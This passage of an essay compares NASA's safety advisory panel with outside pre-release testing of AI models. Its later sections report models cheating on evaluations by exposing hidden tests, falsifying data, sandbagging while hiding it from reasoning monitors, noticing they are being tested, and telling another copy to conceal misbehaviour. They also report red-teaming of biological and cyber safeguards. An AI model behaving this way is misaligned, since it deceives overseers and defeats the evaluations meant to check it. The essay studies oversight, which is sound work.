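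The panel also wanted to move some safety engineers back among the design engineers. NASA had separated the two groups after Challenger to make the safety engineers more independent, but the panel thought the separation had gone too far. Safety staff tended to arrive after a design was complete, and sometimes only after an accident, when changes were expensive. The panel proposed that these engineers help with the design while a different group checked the results and reported separately. NASA staff also saw a posting to a safety office as the end of a career, so the panel recommended requiring experience in one for managers of major programs.

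An appendix to the same report is hard to reconcile with this warning. NASA's Administrator had asked the panel about the task force's proposal for an independent safety office that would hold one of three "keys" to a launch. The panel answered that the current process already met the need for an independent safety organisation, as long as the headquarters safety office kept its power to stop a launch. It thought a new office would become important only if NASA handed its own safety functions to a contractor. Managers could therefore have cited the report either for or against reform.

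The panel also had little success with a smaller request for independence. In its report for 2000, it recommended that the aviation safety officer at every NASA center answer directly to the center's director rather than to the head of flight operations. NASA refused, arguing that the officers could already take a concern to a higher level. The panel said it was disappointed, then closed the recommendation in its report for 2002 and promised to keep exploring the subject.

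### Foam and the flight of October 2002

None of the 43 numbered findings in the panel's reports for 2001 and 2002 concerns the external tank, its foam or the orbiter's heat shield. The reports contain only a few relevant words elsewhere. In October 2002, during flight STS-112, a large piece of foam came off and hit a booster.

| Subject | Report for 2001 | Report for 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| External tank | Three entries in the activity log, including a review of maintenance practices | One entry in the activity log, for a visit to the tank factory |
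| Foam | Nothing | Nothing |
| Debris | Loose objects striking the main engines' nozzles, and debris in orbit | Debris in orbit, and a log entry on loose objects at the launch pads |
| STS-112 | Had not yet flown | A failure in its pyrotechnic circuits, and a log entry for its readiness review |

The panel had considered that something might hit the shuttle during launch. In its report for 2001, it explained how an impact could make the tubes of an engine nozzle leak, which would raise the temperature in the turbines and shut the engine down early. It discussed a stronger nozzle that NASA had considered but not funded. It didn't discuss an impact on the wing or what might come off the tank.

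The panel's most striking omission was the foam loss on STS-112, which managers had declined to log as an anomaly. The panel did report another fault on that flight, when pyrotechnic circuits failed at launch even though they had passed every test. It used this and several leaks and cracks to argue that NASA's inspections were missing the effects of age, and recommended stricter ones. It also noted that the shuttle's safety margins and spare systems had prevented any significant harm. It wrote that NASA had resolved the problems on all five flights in 2002, including STS-112, "with the appropriate discipline and rigor," which was not true of the foam.

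It isn't clear whether any member knew about the foam when the panel wrote this. STS-112 flew in October and the panel was still editing in December, so there was time to include the foam loss. The panel's log also lists the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, where managers accepted the loss. But the log appears to put that meeting in mid-October, at about the time STS-112 was returning to Earth. NASA may not have prepared its argument for accepting the loss by then, so the entry doesn't prove that a panel member heard it.

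Some of the panel's general advice fitted the foam problem closely. In its report for 2002, it criticised NASA for "a culture of fixing the immediate symptom or problem" without looking for the deeper cause. NASA had responded to the foam loss of 1983 in this way. The panel also found that most of NASA's safety statistics recorded trouble only after it had happened, and advised the agency to search its databases of problem reports for trends. Such a search might have revealed the repeated foam losses, even though NASA's records were incomplete.

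In its report for 2001, the panel noted that NASA usually ranked mishaps by how much damage they had done, so an accident that did little damage but could have killed a crew might get only a minor investigation. It suggested that a standing group of independent specialists review every mishap and have the power to raise its ranking according to the harm it could have caused. NASA replied in May 2002 that its reporting systems already required engineers to consider the potential for loss of life whenever equipment behaved abnormally. The panel accepted this and closed the recommendation. Less than five months later, foam hit a booster on STS-112 and caused little harm, and NASA didn't file an anomaly report.

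The decision not to log it also made the shuttle's record look better than it was. In its report for 2001 the panel had cited six launches without significant in-flight anomalies as evidence that the program was operating safely. At the Senate hearing, Michael McCulley, chief operating officer of United Space Alliance, similarly cited a fall in the average number of in-flight anomalies from 20 in fiscal year 1992 to 4 in 2000. That average could fall because managers classified fewer problems as anomalies, even if just as many problems occurred.

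## Did the panel fail, or was it not heeded?

Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different dangers. The panel warned NASA for years about budgets, old equipment and weak safety offices, and NASA acted on only some of the advice. The panel never warned NASA about foam.

### What the critics said

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said little about the panel itself. It called the panel "independent, but often not very influential". In its history of safety at NASA, the board also quoted the panel's 1996 assurance about the single shuttle contract and remarked that the panel's "passing grades proved temporary." Some reporters made the board's criticism sound harsher. The trade magazine Flight International wrote that the board had called the panel ineffective. That word probably came from members of Congress, since CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* attributed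 it to them and reported only that the board had found a lack of influence.

A panel may lack influence because its advice is poor or because the agency doesn't listen, and the board's phrase fits either case. The board's remark about 1996 is fair, but it leaves out the panel's warning to NASA not to be misled by early success.

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the accident board, cautiously told lawmakers that NASA might need to change the panel's membership "to get at the issues that you're concerned about", according to an *Orlando Sentinel* report collected in *September 2003* (Cowing, 2003).

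The Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps set NASA's budget, was much harsher. In Report 108-143 on the 2004 spending bill, excerpted in SpaceRef's *FY 2004 NASA Excerpts (part 1)* (2003), the committee found that the panel had played no material part in giving clear warning signs before the accident. It also found that the panel hadn't provided the "required checks and balances" to notice the faults in NASA's culture. It asked the Administrator to rebuild the panel with recognised experts from industry and academia. Each year, the new panel was to judge whether the shuttle budget was adequate before NASA submitted it, and to report to the committee as well.

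The committee's complaint about culture was right, because the panel had found no sign that workers were reluctant to raise problems in the report it finished just before the accident. Its complaint about warning signs was weaker, because Blomberg had given Congress such warnings in 2001 and 2002 as the panel's chair. The panel also had no power to act as a check on NASA. The accident board was describing NASA's own safety staff when it wrote about missing "checks and balances".

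Congress had some responsibility too. The accident board wasn't convinced that Congress and the White House had given the shuttle the money and support it needed, and the panel had made the same complaint about money in its report for 2001. The committee expressed "strong support and approval" for Administrator Sean O'Keefe's actions. It also set aside $3 million, more than five times the panel's yearly cost, for another group, the Space Flight Advisory Committee, to report directly to Congress on NASA's reforms. Congress had already received this kind of advice from the panel.

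### The resignations

All nine members of the panel and its two consultants resigned on 22 September 2003, about four weeks after the accident board reported. O'Keefe accepted the resignations the next day. The chair, Shirley McCarty, said in a letter that the resignations would give O'Keefe and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel" (quoted in NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign*, 2003).

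She was blunter with the *New York Times*. According to CBS News, she told the paper that the panel felt "a very big sense of frustration". After the accident, the panel had urged NASA to give the shuttle a crew escape system. It had also wanted the safety officer for each flight to be independent of the officials who ran flight operations. She said NASA hadn't been receptive. The disagreement over the escape system had been public since March, when Frederick Gregory, NASA's deputy administrator, objected to wording that he thought implied NASA had given up on the idea.

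Arthur Zygielbaum, another member, told the *Houston Chronicle* that NASA was doing little about safety flaws in the operation of the International Space Station, just as it had ignored the problems that led to the loss of Columbia. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, praised the panel's service and said its advice had "rarely been heeded". O'Keefe took neither side. He said that the accident board's findings showed a need to strengthen many kinds of oversight within NASA, and that the original idea of the panel had to evolve.

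All of these people had something to defend, and Hall exaggerated. NASA had accepted many of the panel's recommendations, including its advice to plan for a longer shuttle life. McCarty's examples don't settle the matter either. An escape system might have helped a crew survive, but neither of her proposals addressed what broke the wing.

### Testing the two explanations

The accident board identified some causes that the panel had warned about in general terms, such as years of tight budgets and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine. The panel's members pointed this out when they resigned, citing their 1995 warning about complacency.

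NASA also resisted advice like the panel's from other reviewers. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", partly because the safety offices at the space centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA never centralised the funding, and the panel was still asking for independent funding twelve years later. In 1999, after several close calls, NASA set up a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team. The team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the program's ability to manage risk, and it too thought the safety staff weren't independent enough. The accident board found that the communication problems the team had described still existed when Columbia was lost. A more forceful panel might therefore have done no better.

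But the 1999 team also saw, as the panel did not, that the program was wrongly using past success to justify accepting more risk, which is how managers came to accept foam loss. Two years later, the panel itself cited six launches without significant anomalies as evidence that the program was operating safely. It also kept qualifying its warnings by saying that the shuttle was safe for now. The panel was right about the long-term dangers, but a manager short of money could easily have taken these assurances to mean that the repairs could wait.

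The panel failed on foam, as did almost everybody at NASA. The accident board found that people throughout the organisation tolerated the problem without enough engineering evidence. Panel members learned most of what they knew from NASA and its contractors, so they were likely to absorb the same attitude.

NASA's briefings to the accident board could be misleading. NASA first told the board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that the program's safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools for a proper assessment. The board also repeatedly heard in briefings and interviews that foam strikes had never threatened flight safety. It could investigate for months and run its own impact tests, but the panel's members had no comparable resources.

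The panel's members may also have been cut off from worried employees. Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch, told the *Huntsville Times* that the panel couldn't accept information from whistleblowers because its material was public record. If he was right, an engineer who distrusted the foam analysis had no confidential way to tell the panel. Cowing thought Congress could fix this by giving a subcommittee the power to accept such information.

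Nobody can know whether NASA would have listened to a specific warning about foam, but its handling of Columbia's last flight isn't encouraging. While the crew was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike. The accident board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise, but the engineers had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The board considered this the main reason communication was so poor. If managers were that distant from their own engineers, outside advisers might not have reached them either. A warning before launch would at least have given NASA more time to run the tests.

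### The new panel

O'Keefe announced nine new members on 18 November 2003, eight weeks after the resignations. Joseph Dyer, who later led the dispute over commercial crew, became chair. Steve Wallace, who ran accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration, had served on the accident board, and Deborah Grubbe, DuPont's director of safety, had been one of its consultants. Walt Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, and Rosemary O'Leary, a professor of public administration, came from the task group checking NASA's preparations to fly the shuttle again. The Senate committee had suggested recruiting from that group. Other members had run safety for the US Air Force, Delta Air Lines and the aluminium company Alcoa.

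NASA (2003) stressed that none of the new panel's members was a current or former employee or contractor of the agency. This was true only in a narrow sense, since Augustine Esogbue, an engineering professor, had done NASA-funded research. Cantrell had also sat on the old panel.

O'Keefe said he wanted the panel to make the new commitment to safety permanent. Under the charter printed in its *First Quarterly Report for 2004* (2004), the panel would examine how NASA managed risk and analysed trends. NASA also revoked administrative procedures that had built up over the years, so that the panel could choose its own agenda. These were sensible responses to the accident, because somebody analysing trends would have had a better chance of noticing repeated foam losses.

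The panel had also lacked engineers of its own. O'Keefe said that it could now assign tasks to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a new group of NASA engineers who carry out independent tests and analyses, and that this would provide "a deep capacity" for outside oversight. But the charter he signed the same day doesn't mention the center, so the arrangement depended on the Administrator's word. The center's engineers could have answered the panel's technical questions, but they worked for the agency that the panel was reviewing.

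The charter left out the Senate committee's requests for budget reviews and reports to Congress. The panel's first letter to O'Keefe, in February 2004, said that NASA's commitment to safety was "very obvious to us". The panel later became much more critical, particularly over commercial crew.

### The Starliner test flight

In 2024 the panel was able to watch NASA deal with a dangerous fault as it happened. That June, Boeing's Starliner, one of the two capsules developed under the Commercial Crew Program, made its first flight with astronauts. As Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams approached the International Space Station, the capsule leaked helium and five of its thrusters failed, leaving it unable to move forward. The crew flew it by hand until four of the thrusters were working again, and then docked. After about two months of tests, NASA still couldn't say how likely the thrusters were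 to fail again. It brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel sat in on flight readiness reviews and questioned NASA's staff in separate meetings. In its report for 2024, the panel presented the episode as an example of good safety culture. It wrote that NASA had assumed there was a risk and was "demanding proof that the mission was safe", and that everyone with relevant expertise had a proper say.

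Independent investigators working for NASA took a very different view of the process. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes their 312-page report, which NASA released in February 2026. They held 66 interviews with people from senior managers to engineers. Some interviewees felt that NASA had been expected to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident had found the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data, and one person compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings.

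The investigators also found that thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. Even before those flights, tests had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had approved them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. As with the foam, managers had grown used to a fault that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

The panel was right that NASA made a safe decision in the end. On the empty capsule's return, another thruster failed in the module where the astronauts would have sat. One backup remained, and the investigators concluded that losing it would have killed a crew. The panel had also noticed some of the weaknesses behind the trouble. It couldn't tell how the backup requirement for that module's thrusters had been waived, apparently without the data to justify it. It found that Boeing and NASA had been unsure who should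 make some safety decisions. Before the flight, the panel had asked NASA's leaders whether contractors might end up making such decisions, and they had assured it that everyone understood their responsibilities.

The panel's praise for the culture is harder to defend. Its members judge culture largely from conversations with NASA's leaders and with groups such as the astronaut office. The investigators also interviewed line engineers and asked specifically how the meetings had gone. The panel has always had trouble finding out what people lower down think, and it misjudged NASA's culture in a similar way in 2002.

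By December 2025, the panel had become more critical. Panel member Charlie Precourt argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. That would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew returned. In its report for 2025, the panel recommended that NASA require such declarations to be timely. NASA had made a similar mistake with the foam loss of October 2002.

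NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted the investigators' advice and, 20 months after the flight, classed it as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. The category covers unexpected losses of control and accidents that cause more than $2 million in damage, as well as disasters like Columbia. The panel can take only part of the credit, because the investigators had recommended the same classification and Isaacman was new to the job. In a NASA press release about the panel's report, he agreed that the agency had to improve how it declared anomalies but announced no new rule.

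He also promised not to put another crew on Starliner until engineers understood the faults and had fixed them. In February, NASA officials still talked of a crewed flight as early as the end of 2026. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported in September that astronauts won't fly on Starliner until 2028, because the capsule needs more safety redesigns. The delay bears out the panel's concern in its report for 2024, when it wasn't sure a second capsule would be ready before the space station closes. Most of the station's partners plan to retire it by 2030.

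In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 Annual Report*, chairman Brian Babin thanked the panel for its "important work in providing independent oversight". In 2003, senators had blamed the panel for missing faults in NASA's culture. It missed similar faults in 2024, but this time the astronauts survived, and the panel later changed its mind.

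### Artemis and other recent advice

NASA's responses to the panel's formal recommendations since 2019 are mixed.

| Year | What the panel recommended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Replace the space station's old spacesuits before the risk became unmanageable | The company developing new ones withdrew, and at the end of 2024 NASA still had no replacement on the way |
| 2021 | Set a long-term strategy, govern the agency as a whole and manage its programs together | NASA started a planning effort called NASA 2040 and put the Moon missions under one office |
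| 2022 | Plan and fund a controlled end for the space station | NASA hired SpaceX in June 2024 to build a vehicle to bring it down |
| 2023 | Plan in detail for the commercial stations that will replace it | The panel still called the strategy "aspirational" in its report for 2024 |
| 2025 | Re-examine Artemis III, then the planned Moon landing | Isaacman turned it into a flight in Earth orbit and left the landing to Artemis IV |

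The panel had worried about how the station would be deorbited for more than a decade before NASA signed the contract with SpaceX to do it. NASA has responded best to the panel's concerns when it could reorganise itself or pay a company to solve a defined problem. Progress on the spacesuits and commercial stations also depends on whether companies stay in the business and whether Congress provides enough money.

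The heat shield on the uncrewed Artemis I lost more material than expected during reentry in 2022. In December 2024, NASA announced that Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the Moon program, would use its existing shield and follow a different path back to Earth. The panel hadn't yet reviewed the engineering, although one of its members had chaired a separate independent review of the shield. The crew flew around the Moon and returned safely in April 2026.

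Artemis III is the best example of NASA changing a major plan in the direction the panel wanted. In its reports for 2023 and 2024, the panel warned that NASA was trying to do too many things for the first time on one mission. The lander and spacesuits were new, the lander had to refuel in orbit, and the crew would land near the Moon's South Pole. The panel also pointed out that NASA was buying the lander and suits as services, which gave it less direct control over their safety. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel doubted in its report for 2025 that SpaceX could finish its hardware and refuelling tests in time.

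Isaacman changed the mission soon after taking office. Astronauts will now practise docking in Earth orbit with test versions of landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and in October 2026 the panel said it was very pleased with the change. It isn't clear how much the panel influenced him. NASA had heard the warning for about two years before he took office and hadn't changed the plan, and if the landers weren't going to be ready, Isaacman had another reason to act.

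Artemis IV now carries most of the risks that worried the panel. SpacePolicyOnline reported in October that Precourt noted the lander would be the first to use supercold propellants on the Moon's surface. The crew would also have fewer ways to abandon a landing than Apollo's astronauts had. SpaceX plans to demonstrate the transfer of such propellants in space in early 2027 and to land without a crew late that year. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon in 2028, before President Trump leaves office and China gets there, and hopes for a second landing the same year. The panel plans to send him almost the same recommendation about Artemis IV that it made about Artemis III.

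## How much time and access do private testers get before an AI model is released?

In the best-documented recent cases, private testers had between three days and four weeks to examine a new AI model before its release. The company decides how long they get, which version they test and what else they may see. Some testers can now read the model's reasoning traces, test versions without safeguards and send the company written questions. They get this access by agreement, as NASA's panel does, and the company can offer less next time.

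### The tests since 2025

METR tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had worked in "a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. A rushed test like this tends to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached the "High" danger threshold in any of the areas it tracks.

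Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card in May 2025 and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. Early testing gave Anthropic time to fix the model, but Apollo's findings described a version the public never used, and outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's claim that the fix had worked.

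OpenAI gave METR much more time and access for GPT-5. METR got access four weeks before the release on 7 August 2025. According to Sato, a METR staff member, it sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two additions to its usual tests. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning traces, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

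In November 2025 METR used the same approach for a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about the abilities the company expected the model to have and the pressures the model had faced in training. METR's conclusion therefore depended on the accuracy of those assertions, just as the panel's conclusions depend on the accuracy of NASA's briefings.

By June 2026 OpenAI was sharing still more. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version of the model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, the raw reasoning traces and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving the model inside the company. METR didn't say how many days it had for the test.

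The extra access didn't produce a reliable measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark them. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 13 to 11,400. METR trusted none of these numbers and concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shown it, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

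Many outside groups tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and two security companies, Irregular and Gray Swan. Four unnamed firms also tried to get round the safeguards. Apollo had a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because the testing window was short and, in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested.

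OpenAI's section on AI self-improvement, the subject closest to METR's work, reports five evaluations and names no outside tester for any of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of METR's model evaluations. In November 2026 the list had nine reports from 2025 and only two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It didn't include GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, or Google's Gemini 4. Other outsiders may have tested those models, and METR has moved some of its effort to studying how companies assess risk across all their models.

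OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. SecureBio's pre-release test of the model took 18 days from first access to final report, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Test | Time and version | What the company supplied | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Relatively short", in METR's words | Use of the models | METR's own report |
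| Apollo on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early version, which Anthropic changed before release | Use of the early version | Anthropic's system card |
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Access from four weeks before release | Reasoning traces and answers to a checklist | METR's report, with OpenAI's approval |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final version; METR doesn't give the length | Reasoning traces, a version without safeguards, answers to a questionnaire, internal incidents | METR's report, with OpenAI's approval |
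| Apollo on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days with a near-final version | Reasoning traces for two days | OpenAI's system card |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 18 days; updated launch candidates arrived after 11 | Versions with biological safeguards on, partly off and removed | SecureBio's own report, 15 days after release |

### Did OpenAI cut its testing time?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. The newspaper's sources said competition had led OpenAI to shorten testing so that it could release models faster. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested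 its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

METR's remark about o3 in the same month fits this account, but the later cases don't show a steady decline. METR had four weeks to test GPT-5 and SecureBio had more than two for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, the kind of short access the newspaper described. Companies and testers give dates for only some tests, so outsiders can't calculate an average.

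OpenAI's point about efficiency is partly right. An AI system can read thousands of reasoning traces faster than any human team, and testers who already have a set of tests can run it on each new model. Apollo was able to run a single task on Astra 30,000 times in three days because OpenAI let Apollo send requests at high speed. Automation helps less when testers need to think of a new test, or when a danger shows up only after people have used a model for weeks.

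Companies also release models much more often than they did in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than five months after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra in between. A six-month test of GPT-5.6 Sol that began on the day of METR's report would still be running now. Testing each model for as long as GPT-4 would therefore mean slowing releases or accepting that each report describes a model OpenAI has already replaced.

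Testers can also run out of time when a company changes the safeguards late in a test. In April 2026, after OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5, even UK AISI could not check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, which published the dates of its test, received access on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the release. OpenAI protects its models against biological misuse by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor the conversation and block dangerous answers. SecureBio got one version with the biological classifiers switched off, one with neither protection, and others with the full safeguards that the public would have.

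SecureBio gave the model the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. The first version with the classifiers off scored about 61 per cent, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. These scores leave out the questions the model refused to answer. SecureBio also had the model carry out long tasks by itself as an agent. One task was to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Another tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Virologists also questioned the model by hand.

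SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, after four days. Overall, the model wasn't clearly more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra, and on the DNA screening task the version without safeguards scored slightly lower than its predecessor. But the version without classifiers refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests in that task, while earlier models in the same condition had refused them all. Sometimes the new model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio noted that a user might apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence.

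On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions. With its classifiers off, the new model refused every request in the task. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio published its account on 2 December.

This was a success, and it came much faster than the panel's success with its 2008 recommendation on accident reviews. An outside tester found a specific fault, and OpenAI corrected it within a week of hearing about it. The fault was also the easiest kind to fix, because OpenAI could correct it without delaying the release or admitting that the model was too dangerous to sell. If SecureBio had found something worse in the final versions, OpenAI would have had four days to deal with it before the launch, and the public would have used the model for 15 days before reading about it.

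Some studies take longer than 18 days. The most direct way to test whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon is to give volunteers harmless laboratory work and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Recruiting the volunteers and doing the laboratory work both take time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without waiting for such studies. As a precaution, it treated the model as a "High" biological risk based on question sets, and wrote that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

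A short test can also miss rare behaviour, although running tests faster makes up for some of the lost time. Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs. A tester who could manage only 100 runs would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. A tester who can run the model quickly may therefore find more in three days than a slower one would in three weeks. But even 10,000 runs cover only the situation the tester thought of, and employees using a model for daily work put it in many others. OpenAI learned from internal use, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

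### What black-box access can't show

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) described what testers miss with black-box access. Testers can't examine the parts of a system separately, and the model's explanations of its own answers may be wrong. They also have to find weaknesses largely by trial and error, while someone who can see the model's internal calculations can search for them directly. Casper and his colleagues wanted auditors to have "white-box" access, to inspect and modify the model itself, and "outside-the-box" access to documents about how the company built and tested it.

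SecureBio's test shows why it is useful to test a model and its safeguards separately. In the DNA screening task, every version with the full safeguards refused every request throughout testing. A tester with access only to the public product would have reported a perfect result and missed that the underlying model had stopped refusing. This matters because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and companies may switch them off for customers they trust.

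The attempts to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards offer a rougher comparison between outsiders and insiders. The four private firms had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, meaning they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. They found no way round the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, and one part of it used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. The search found new ways to get the model's help with attacks on software, and OpenAI then blocked them. OpenAI wrote that the privileged access made weaknesses easier to find. Access probably wasn't the only difference, because the insiders may also have had more computing power and OpenAI may have applied a looser standard to its own findings.

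OpenAI's staff also found more than Irregular did when they tested Astra's ability to attack software. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used, hardened browser without their help. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who had seen only Irregular's results would have had less reason to put Astra in OpenAI's "Critical" category.

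Reading a model's reasoning traces used to solve part of the problem, as it did for METR with GPT-5. It is especially useful against sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose gives the same wrong answer as one that doesn't know. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

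Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and nobody has shown that it underperforms unprompted. In another OpenAI test, a monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage, but seeing the actions helped much less against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of programming tasks and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught none of the cases, and one that also saw the actions caught 2.1 per cent. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning reveals less about frontier models than it used to, so the problem isn't confined to Astra.

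In June, METR said it was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It said a normal test before release could never settle whether they had, because a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

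Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, a model that fitted the description. OpenAI had replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Astra was also much better at controlling what its reasoning revealed. OpenAI attributes the improvement in behaviour to better training, which may well be the whole explanation. But Apollo's three days were far too short to rule out that Astra had become better at hiding misbehaviour. A tester would probably need to know how OpenAI had trained the model, including whether the training had rewarded it for behaving well or only for appearing to.

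### Secrecy, security and competition

The testers' contracts are mainly about secrecy. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR defended the arrangement because it thinks companies should be able to share technical details with outsiders without having them published, and because it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and that the public therefore shouldn't rely on the test as formal oversight.

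Sato also listed the kinds of material redacted from METR's GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and some context about the interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The checklist redactions are the most unfortunate, because METR's confidence depended partly on OpenAI's answers and readers can't judge the exact questions.

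NASA withheld information about commercial crew from the panel, saying it had to protect its contractors' secrets. An agreement like METR's would have addressed that concern, since it lets outsiders see confidential material but bars them from publishing it. In exchange, the company gets some influence over the report.

Other testers work on different terms. SecureBio says OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio kept control of its own methods. It published a full technical report and compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing. Apollo's and Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra appeared in OpenAI's system card, where OpenAI decided how much space they got and in what context they appeared. To its credit, OpenAI included Apollo's warning that the good results proved little.

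Companies also limit access for security. A model without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands, and after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI encrypted Astra's files and restricted who could use them. It withheld the details of the browser attack because the browser's maker might not yet have fixed the flaws. These are good reasons to keep things from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from a vetted tester. OpenAI showed selected outsiders the biological attack scenarios that it won't publish, and gave SecureBio a version of the model without biological safeguards. Casper and his colleagues had proposed ways to give auditors deeper access without letting the model leave the company, such as working on its premises or through a controlled connection.

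Competition is a better explanation for the short testing windows than secrecy or security, because each week of testing before a release gives rivals another week to release first. The *Financial Times*' sources gave this explanation, and companies have an obvious reason not to give it themselves. A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement and connects through a secure channel could keep the same secrets for a month, so neither secrecy nor security explains why a test should last only three days.

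### Who pays

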